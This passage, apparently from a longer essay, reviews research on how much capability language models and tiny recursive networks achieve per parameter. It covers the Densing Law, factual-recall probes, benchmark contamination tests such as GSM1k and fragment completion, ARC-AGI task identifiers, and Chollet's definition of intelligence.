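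The bottleneck also limits only what an animal inherits, and learning can store more information in its synapses. Natural selection acts on inherited wiring only through the problems that an animal's ancestors faced. As with the compression bound, success on those problems does not guarantee success on other kinds, such as telling three shapes from four in a laboratory maze.

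## Capability per parameter in released language models

Developers have released hundreds of language models with known parameter counts, and new small models regularly match the scores of older, larger ones. These models provide far more data than the few dozen species that biologists can compare. But the models differ in much more than size, so scores per parameter could rise for several reasons besides more general procedures.

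### How the Densing Law study measures density

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compares each model with a family of reference models, much as the encephalization quotient compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Dividing a model's score by its parameter count would be a poor measure because scores rise much more slowly than size, so the smallest models would nearly always rank highest.

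They trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and measured their loss on worked answers to benchmark questions. To these measurements they fitted the curve

$$\mathcal{L} = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta},$$

where $N$ and $D$ are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The loss falls as either $N$ or $D$ grows.

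Most of the reference models scored no better than guessing, so Xiao and colleagues could not use them to work out how loss relates to score. Instead, they fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to score using stronger models from their own MiniCPM family. The two curves together predict the score of a reference model of any size after training on one trillion tokens. A model's effective parameter size is the size at which a reference model is predicted to get the same score. Capability density is the effective size divided by the actual size.

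Suppose the reference models would score 40% with 2 billion parameters, 50% with 4 billion and 60% with 8 billion. A new model that scores 60% with 2 billion parameters has an effective size of 8 billion and a density of 4. In this example, every ten points doubles the density, so anything that adds ten points, including practice on similar questions, looks the same as doubling the model's size.

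Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The five benchmarks were MMLU for knowledge, BBH for logic, MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for programming. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, from 2024, reached about 3. A line through the densest models at each date implied that the maximum density doubled about every 95 days. The published version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University.

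Other data show a similar trend. *Small models, big threats* (2026) used scores for over 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and found that the size needed for a score of 0.35 fell about tenfold in a year, close to the elevenfold drop that a doubling time of 3.5 months would produce. On *CogToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about what other people think, Qwen2.5-7B beat the older and larger Llama-2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B. Progress has been uneven, though. *CyberCertBench* (2026) reports large gains on cybersecurity exams among models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, but Llama 4 did no better than Llama 3, and Gemma 3 did worse on average than Gemma 2. The Densing Law describes only the densest models of each period, so it can hold even if many new models do not improve on their predecessors.

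The exact growth rate is less certain than the direction of the trend. A density of 3 gives Gemma-2-9B an effective size of 27 billion parameters, over 30 times the largest model that Xiao and colleagues trained to fit the curve from size to loss. They checked the curve from loss to score on two much larger models, but this did not test the curve from size to loss at that scale. They also say that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found the same sensitivity in a related measure, the reduction in training compute that better algorithms bring.

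### A test of obscure facts

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether small models have also come to recall more facts. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that nobody could work out, such as the year a little-known museum opened or the research field of a particular computer scientist. The questions are divided into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each, based on which of six models of increasing size answered them correctly. For example, the second tier holds questions that Qwen 2.5 7B got right and Qwen 2.5 0.5B got wrong, and the seventh holds questions that all six got wrong.

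Li removed 89 ambiguous questions and then compared scores with size for 93 open models, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.910$), and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points.

This fit partly results from how Li built the test. He dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller boundary model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not. That removes some bad questions, but it also favors questions that larger models are more likely to answer correctly.

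To look for a trend over time, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and estimated how much scores rose per month at a fixed size. If the Densing Law held for these facts, 3.5 months of progress would be worth as much as doubling the parameters. In this sample a doubling added

$$0.149 \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.045,$$

or 4.5 points, so scores should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The actual estimate was 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The data rule out the Densing rate but not a slower one. At the top of the interval, the number of parameters needed for a given factual score would still halve about every 14 months.

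Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-examined the first version of Li's paper. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. They also found that the code set negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, which raised the scores of small models that guessed a lot. GPT-5.5's developer does not publish its parameter count. Correcting both problems cut the estimate from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and removed the penalty for wrong answers that had produced the negative scores. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

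The trend over time stayed flat in every check Sturb and LawrenceC ran. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, and excluded models that write out their reasoning and the open models Li had used to set the tiers. They add that the result does not refute the Densing Law in general, because Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover the recall of obscure facts.

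### Do procedures compress while facts do not?

Li attributes the difference between the two trends to the kind of information involved. A procedure can cover many cases in little space, as Levesque's pamphlet on addition does, so better training can find a more compact version or waste less space on it. An arbitrary fact can't be compressed in this way. If an institution could have opened in any year from 1500 to 2025, recording the right year takes about nine bits, however well the model reasons. Xu and colleagues relied on a similar division when they proposed that VibeThinker-3B has a small "reasoning core".

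The nine-bit limit, however, applies to information and only indirectly to parameters. Networks typically store 2 to 4 bits in each 16-bit parameter, so a better training method might pack more facts into the same model without compressing any of them. Li's result shows that developers have not done this in the models tested, but does not show that it is impossible.

Li tested the factual half of the explanation much more thoroughly than the procedural half. For the comparison, he estimated the monthly gain at a fixed model size from developers' published scores on four benchmarks, without running a reasoning test of his own.

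| Test | Open models | Gain per month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 |

At the GPQA rate, models of a given size would gain 24 points in a year. Something other than the storage of obscure facts has clearly improved. But none of the three fast-rising benchmarks isolates reasoning, since all of them also require knowledge of the subject. Developers also choose which scores to publish, and their testing conditions vary. Li relies on these scores and on the Densing Law to support the claim that procedures in particular have become more compact, but the Densing Law's benchmarks are open to the same doubts. Shortcuts also take up little room, so small models that had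 learned better shortcuts would produce the same pattern.

### Other reasons for rising density

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the increase to more and better training data. Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion carefully cleaned tokens. Cleaner data could help a model learn general procedures, but more data also means more training compute per parameter. Sturb and LawrenceC ask whether the extra compute alone could explain the Densing Law.

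The amounts are large enough to matter. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with 77 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model is small to store and run, but it was not small to train.

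If extra compute explains part of the trend, the compute needed for a given capability should fall more slowly than the number of parameters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of a fourfold to eightfold fall in compute a year, compared with elevenfold for parameters under the Densing Law. This difference fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because some of the intervals run from 1 or 2 up to 10.

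Developers have also trained models on the kinds of questions found in benchmarks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models of up to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, which included about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

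The researchers could also create the lead by giving the practice only to copies of the older models, which then beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Results on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, suggest that the newer models had learned how to handle a type of question more than they had stored particular answers. The newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to its wording, but they did when the same questions came with a list of options to pick from.

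The results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are a serious challenge to reading higher scores as better reasoning, at least for models of that period. They do not show that density stayed the same, because the comparison held training compute constant, not parameter count, and a small model trained on far more text could still be denser. The researchers measured how much practice raises scores on the benchmark, not how well it transfers to other problems. Hundreds of thousands of worked mathematics problems might teach methods that carry over, so the results do not show that the practice taught only tricks.

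Contamination can raise density in the same way, because leaked test questions raise a model's score without increasing its size. Xiao and colleagues tested base models partly to avoid the benchmark-like material used in later training. They acknowledge that many developers now also use such material in the first stage of training, which makes some density estimates inaccurate.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", did not reliably raise density in Xiao and colleagues' sample. They compared several models made by distillation or by pruning, which removes the parts of a network that seem to matter least, with the larger models they came from. Only Gemma-2-9B, which learned from Gemma-2-27B, was denser than its parent. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the other small models had too little training after compression.

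### The choice of denominator

A model's ranking can depend heavily on which parameters count towards its size. Gemma-2-9B, with an effective size of 27 billion parameters and a density of about 3, was among the densest models in the study. Counting its teacher's 27 billion parameters as well raises its actual size to 36 billion and lowers its density to 0.75, below that of the reference models.

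Counting the whole teacher penalizes the student too much if the teacher has other uses or other students, but leaving it out favors the student too much. The right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to run a model on a phone, or to know whether the student has room to store a set of answers, can ignore the teacher. Someone asking how much computation it took to find the student's procedures needs to count the teacher's computation too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its compute estimates because it counts only the final training run.

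Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts: the total, and the active parameters that process a given token. Among 41 such models, Li found that the total predicted factual scores better ($R^2 = 0.67$) than the active count did ($R^2 = 0.41$). Sturb and LawrenceC, who saw a similar gap in the first version of Li's work, think the $R^2$ values exaggerate the difference. Most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and this narrow range limits how much variation the active count can explain. When they measured how well each count recovered a model's true size, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for the total and 1.69 for the active count.

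Training experiments separate the two counts more cleanly. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, trained models either to memorize a large phone book or to find the shortest path through a random network of points. A mixture-of-experts model memorized the phone book as well as an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, using much less computation. Widening an ordinary model's layers improved performance on shortest paths, but adding experts did not. The researchers also proved that a one-layer model below a certain width cannot solve some path problems, however many experts it has.

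In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in models trained on 125 billion tokens of ordinary text and mathematics. As they added experts, up to 256 per layer, accuracy on trivia questions kept rising. Accuracy on GSM8K rose only up to a point and could then fall, even though the models kept getting better at predicting text. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token did better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning and extra computation when answering did not change the pattern.

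Total parameter count is the better measure of size for recalling facts, while active computation matters more for multi-step problems. A single density figure based on total parameters combines the two kinds of task, though the line between them is not sharp. For example, Jelassi and colleagues group HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, with reasoning tasks, on which active parameters mattered most. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, HellaSwag results followed the same pattern as results on the trivia questions.

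Models can also be compared by compute per answer, which can reverse a ranking when a small model writes a long solution, though this need not happen on every task. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared models of different sizes on addition and three other simple algorithmic tasks. Larger models solved harder problems, but their correct solutions were not systematically shorter. On a problem that both a smaller and a larger model can solve, the larger one therefore tends to use more computation, because it uses more per token. On AIME problems, by contrast, the length of Limite's solutions offsets much of the advantage of having few parameters.

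Written reasoning improves models' accuracy on factual questions only slightly. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without it and found an average gain of 2.3 points on his questions, with no gain in the most obscure tier. Written reasoning may help a model retrieve facts it has stored, but it cannot supply facts the model lacks.

A model that searches the web can answer Li's questions without storing the answers, and one that runs a calculator can multiply without having learned how. When a model uses such tools, its parameter count describes only part of the system that produced the score. Li therefore excluded scores obtained with search or other tools from his comparison of benchmarks.

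### Parameters and synapses

In interviews in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, applied a similar ratio to people. He said that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models have at most about a trillion, yet a model such as GPT-4 contains far more knowledge than any one person does. He suggested that these models may have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections than the brain does.

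People may know less than language models because they have read less, whereas the argument assumes that they would know more if their brains stored knowledge more efficiently. At the rate of about 16.7 bits per second that Shieber used for speech, someone who listened for 16 hours a day for 80 years would take in about 28 billion bits. A model with 14 billion parameters could store all of that at 2 bits per parameter. A training text of 15 trillion tokens contains about 60 trillion bits, some 2,000 times as much as the lifetime of speech. Hinton noted in 2014 that people have about $10^{14}$ synapses but live for only about $10^9$ seconds. A brain therefore has far more connections relative to its experience than a language model does, and the way it learns may be suited to having so little experience per connection.

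A synapse is also not equivalent to a parameter. A language model applies the same parameters to every token in a text, but a synapse acts at only one place in the brain. The fly's optic lobe repeats similar circuits in column after column, whereas an artificial network can store such a circuit once and use it everywhere. Counting connections therefore makes the brain look larger than an artificial network that does the same job. Synapses can also strengthen or weaken within a fraction of a second as signals pass through them, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training.

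Most of the brain also does things that a test of knowledge doesn't measure, such as controlling movement and processing vision. Dividing a person's knowledge of history or chemistry by their total number of synapses therefore understates how much they know per synapse used for that knowledge.

Even with a fair count, Hinton's comparison would measure how much a system knows for its size. Knowing many facts with few connections suggests dense storage, but a system could store facts densely without being able to solve a new kind of problem.

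## New test questions for small models with high scores

Limite and VibeThinker-3B match models many times their size on the 2026 AIME. These scores are impressive if the models worked out the answers, but they are also surprising enough to raise the suspicion that test questions leaked into the training data.

### Why a surprising score suggests a leak

In an invented example, a small model and a large one both score 90% on a well-known test. Beforehand, an observer gives each model a 10% chance of having trained on leaked questions. A model that has done so will reach 90% with probability 0.9 whatever its size, since even a small model has ample room for a benchmark's answers. Without a leak, the large model would reach 90% with probability 0.5, and the small one with a probability of only 0.02. After the observer sees the small model's score, the probability that it had a leak is

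$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 0.83.$$

Replacing 0.02 with 0.5 gives 0.17 for the large model. Although the two models have the same score, the small one probably had the questions in advance and the large one probably did not.

The result depends on how surprising the small model's score is. Small models have improved quickly, so another observer might give one a 0.3 probability of reaching 90% without a leak. The probability of a leak would then be only 25%.

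Suppose the small model takes a new test of equal difficulty and scores 90% again. The probability of this is 0.02 if it had relied on a leak and, say, 0.9 if it had not. The odds of a leak therefore fall from 5:1 to 1:9, a probability of 10%.

A model may still do well on new questions because it has practiced many of the same type. As *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out, a model that has seen 10,000 school mathematics problems may be able to solve the next one just by completing a familiar pattern.

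### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), at the company Scale AI, tested whether GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, had leaked into models' training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they compared models' scores on GSM8K and on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems.

A lower score on the new problems would mean little if they were harder. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with the same number of steps, without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answers disagreed. They also removed problems until the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. People who tried to spot one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20%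 expected from guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems, slightly more than the 4.1 they solved from the old set.

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8 percentage points, from 43.7% to 35.7%. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, lost less than a point or scored higher on the new problems.

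Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop. Its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test.

To look for memorization more directly, they measured the probability that each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger score drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability and their scores hardly dropped, although a few GSM8K problems were in their training data. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL assigned it a fairly low probability and lost 7.2 points. Developers can tune a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, for example by collecting similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores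 best.

Small models usually have lower scores, so whether they dropped more than larger models with similar scores is a separate question. The table groups open models from the published results by GSM8K score and size, leaving out those with between 8 and 34 billion parameters. The last column shows the drop for the same models when the prompt used worked examples from outside GSM8K.

| GSM8K score | Parameters | Models | Average GSM8K score | Average drop (points) | Drop with other prompt |
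|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | up to 8 billion | 6 | 50.1% | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| 40–60% | 34 billion or more | 6 | 49.7% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 70–90% | up to 8 billion | 4 | 78.1% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 70–90% | 34 billion or more | 6 | 78.7% | 1.8 | 0.4 |

At equal scores, the small models lost more, as the argument from surprise predicts. The groups are small, though, and many of the models are variants of one another. There are also exceptions, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which lost less than a point under the standard prompt.

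But the drops account for only a small part of the scores, and even the models that dropped most could solve many new problems. Phi-2, which has less than 4% as many parameters as Llama-2-70B, scored 56.6% on GSM8K, slightly above the larger model's 55.2%. On GSM1k, Phi-2 fell to 50.4% while Llama-2-70B got 54.4%. Phi-2's lead came from something specific to GSM8K, but it still solved half of a set of problems written after it was trained.

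### Completing questions from fragments

Researchers can also look for leaked questions without writing a new test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the beginning of a benchmark question and checked whether they could supply the rest. They wanted to explain why reinforcement learning improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random, but did little for Llama models.

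One problem in the MATH-500 benchmark is to count the whole numbers $n$ greater than 1 for which $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. Given only the opening words, which do not mention $2^{24}$, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then answered it correctly. Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question. The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a question exactly when given the first 60%.

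| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions. It could not do this for LiveMathBench, which appeared after the model's release. The two models are nearly the same size, so the difference between them comes from their training data.

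For a clean comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates calculations with 1 to 20 steps from random whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. On this RandomCalculation set, the Qwen2.5 models did worse as the number of steps rose, as expected if they were calculating. Training with random rewards no longer produced reliable gains. When trained with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model, but Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not.

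Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked questions explain the gains from random rewards. This is plausible, but RandomCalculation is not just newer than MATH-500. It also contains only arithmetic, and the researchers used a different reward that gave partial credit for close answers. The fragment test is stronger evidence of a leak. Neither result shows that the Qwen model couldn't do mathematics, and it learned better than the other model on the clean set.

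### Contests held after a model's release

Mathematics contests supply new questions every year. *Seirênes* (2026) points out that AIME 2026 and the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) took place after the release of the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models it tested, so those models could hardly have trained on the problems.

*Think Twice* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters scored 63.75% on AIME 2026. The model scored 34.85% on the February 2026 HMMT and 35.83% on the February 2025 HMMT, which took place before its release. Contests vary in difficulty, but a model that depended on leaked answers should have done noticeably worse on the later one.

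The highest scores for small models come with a weaker guarantee that the test questions were not in the training data. Xu and colleagues released VibeThinker-3B in June 2026, four months after AIME 2026. Using the method that checks claims across many solutions, it also scored 95.4 on HMMT 2025 and 80.6 on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems from November 2025. All these questions existed before the model's release, so their dates do not rule out a leak. The dates do not rule out a leak for Limite either, and the evidence against one is that its training data was filtered.

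The length of a model's answers can also hint at whether it is recalling them. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model at a low reasoning setting answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about ten tokens each, too few for any working. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the same-numbered problems in the 2026 exam. This looks like recall of the older answers, but the evidence is weak because there are only two pairs and the problems in each pair are different.

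Using recent questions does not fully prevent contamination either. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that contamination can include reworded versions of the same questions, and a new contest problem may resemble an older one.

Leaks do not always favour small models. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on 208 questions about future events, some of which had been settled before the models' training data ended. When the ranking excluded those questions, leaving 94, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th place to 6th and Claude Opus fell from 2nd to 9th.

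### Tiny recursive networks

Some of the smallest networks with high scores are not language models. In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a puzzle solver with 27 million parameters. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has about 7 million parameters.

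TRM works by revising a guess. It keeps the puzzle, its current answer and a working state, which is a grid of numbers that plays the part of rough notes. To solve a Sudoku, it does the following:

1. A network with two layers updates the working state six times, each time using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous state.
2. The same network uses the working state to update the answer.
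3. The model goes through both of these stages three times, which completes one improvement step.
4. It takes up to 16 improvement steps.

The model can therefore apply its two layers $7 \times 3 \times 16 = 336$ times to one puzzle. It has few parameters but does a lot of computation with them. During training, the model's answer is compared with the correct solution after every improvement step, so the model learns to improve whatever answer it has reached.

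The Sudoku training set had only 1,000 puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 altered copies of each by shuffling it in ways that respect the rules, such as swapping all the 3s with all the 8s. The test used 423,000 other puzzles. Each maze was 30 squares wide, and its shortest path was more than 110 steps long. The training set had 1,000 mazes, along with rotated and reflected copies of each.

Each task in ARC-AGI, the third kind of puzzle, shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. Every pair follows the same hidden rule, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

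| Test | HRM (27 million parameters) | TRM (5–7 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Maze-Hard | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder) | 5.0% | 7.8% |

DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and zero on the Sudokus and mazes. But R1 is a general language model, while each TRM was trained on one kind of puzzle. The design that did best on Sudoku scored zero when Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on mazes.

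The test puzzles were new to the network, so a leak doesn't explain the Sudoku result. The network's small size may have forced it to find a rule. A version with four layers instead of two scored lower (79.5%), and Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit on so little data.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, trained a plainer network that merged the answer and the working state. It solved over 99% of its training puzzles but only 52.5% to 57.4% of the test puzzles, so a network this small can still overfit badly. They then made most of the state change slowly and read the answer only from its slowest parts. This version beat TRM by 3.8 points with the same number of parameters. Other successors to TRM have reached 99.9% on the same test. Performance therefore depends on how the network updates its answer as well as on its size.

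### Puzzle identifiers on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI seems to offer better evidence of general reasoning, because every task has its own rule. But ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* explains that HRM receives only the grid to transform and an identifier for the task. Neither HRM nor TRM takes a task's example pairs as input and infers the rule from them. HRM learns what each identifier means during training, which includes the example pairs of the test tasks. This is not a leak, because the answers to the test grids stay hidden, but the network cannot attempt a task whose identifier was not in its training data.

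ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested HRM on tasks that are not available online. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with the published 41% on the public tasks, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize expected some drop on ARC-AGI-1 because the two sets of tasks are not equally hard, and thought that a model that had overfitted to the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or lower.

The team then removed or replaced parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

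- An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 points of HRM, so the "hierarchical" design contributed little.
- Letting the model refine its answer once added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from refinement during training.
- When the model trained only on the examples from the 400 test tasks, without the 560 other tasks, its score fell from 41% to 31%. Most of what it needed for a task therefore came from that task or others in the test set.

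Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found the same dependence in TRM. It solved 40% of the tasks with the correct identifiers and none with blank or random ones. They suggest that the identifier may work as a key that retrieves a stored program for the task, with the small network acting as a shared interpreter, but they did not examine the network's internals to check. The 40% also relied on a vote among the model's answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, whereas a single attempt scored 29.25%.

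The identifiers also make the system much larger. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, each altered version of each task has its own list of 512 adjustable numbers. With 960 tasks and 1,000 versions of each, that makes about 490 million numbers, 70 times the 7 million parameters usually given for TRM. The Sudoku and maze networks don't need these lists, so they are still small.

### Transfer within a family of puzzles

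Tiny networks can generalize to much larger puzzles of the same kind. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) describes a network with 32,000 parameters that trained on mazes 30 squares wide. Without further training, it solved 81% of mazes 90 squares wide and 47% of those 120 squares wide. Neither stored paths nor a rule that worked only at the original size could do this.

The same kind of network can also fail on a puzzle that looks trivial. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) gave HRM Sudokus with one row or one cell missing. HRM often found the right answer and then spoiled it by continuing to revise, and it kept its answer stable on only about 75% of these puzzles. Occasionally it never found the single missing digit. HRM had trained on very hard Sudokus, but it did not simply learn the rules from them, because the rules would make nearly finished puzzles the easiest.

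In *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) varied the rules of puzzles to measure how far such transfer goes. They trained networks of about 1.1 million parameters, built much like HRM, on small Sudoku-like puzzles with two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. One rule might forbid repeats on a diagonal, and another might require each number in row 6 to be 3 more than the number above it in row 1, wrapping around after 6. The networks learned which rules applied from either a short symbolic description or two solved examples.

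The networks solved 99% of puzzles that combined familiar rules in new ways when given the description, and 95% when given the examples. They had much more trouble with some new rules. For example, some networks had trained on rules that link two rows and on other kinds of column rule, but never on a rule that links two columns. When given a description of such a rule, they did worse than networks that received no information about the rules. Examples still helped a little. Gangloff and Hůla attribute the failures to gaps in the training data rather than a lack of capacity.

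These results are evidence of something between a narrow shortcut and general reasoning. The networks learn procedures that work on larger mazes and new combinations of rules, but the evidence for transfer is limited to the family of tasks they trained on.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created ARC, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience and its priors (what it knows or assumes before learning). By this definition, if two systems have the same priors and reach the same skill on an unfamiliar task, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent, regardless of how many parameters each has.

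By this standard, TRM's parameter count of five million is irrelevant to its Sudoku result. It trained on a million puzzles, counting shuffled copies, while a person can start solving Sudokus after hearing the rules once. The shuffling also gave the network a prior about which changes to a puzzle make no difference. People have priors too, such as knowing what a row is, and language models have had far more experience than either people or TRM.

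CompressARC, a network by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is better evidence of efficiency. According to ARC Prize (2025), it has only 76,000 parameters and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. For each task, it starts from random values and trains for about 20 minutes on that task alone, looking for the shortest description of the puzzle. It learns from only a few pairs of grids, and anything else it uses comes from its design. Its use of so little data is more remarkable than its size. But because it starts over on each task, solving one puzzle never makes it better at another.

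The measure is hard to apply to large models because outsiders rarely know what those models were trained on. While solving an ARC task, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green, which is correct in ARC's colour scheme, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. The test tasks were hidden, but the model was familiar with the type of task, so its score may overstate how well it adapts to something new.

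### Proofs of open problems

Using questions that nobody has answered avoids leaked answers. If a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, it cannot have stored the proof, however many parameters it has. A shortcut might lead to the right conclusion by luck, but it is very unlikely to produce a valid proof, and mathematicians can check every step.

New results in other sciences can serve the same purpose. ARC Prize mentions an example from December 2025, in which the physicist Steve Hsu obtained a new result in quantum physics from an AI system that repeatedly proposed ideas and checked them. The main task in such cases is to confirm that the result is new, since an obscure paper in the training data might already contain it.

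A model that proves something new may still use techniques from published work, as mathematicians do. Combining them into a new proof requires more than recall, though success in mathematics does not show that the model can reason equally well about other subjects. A new proof rules out a stored answer whether the model has a billion parameters or ten trillion.
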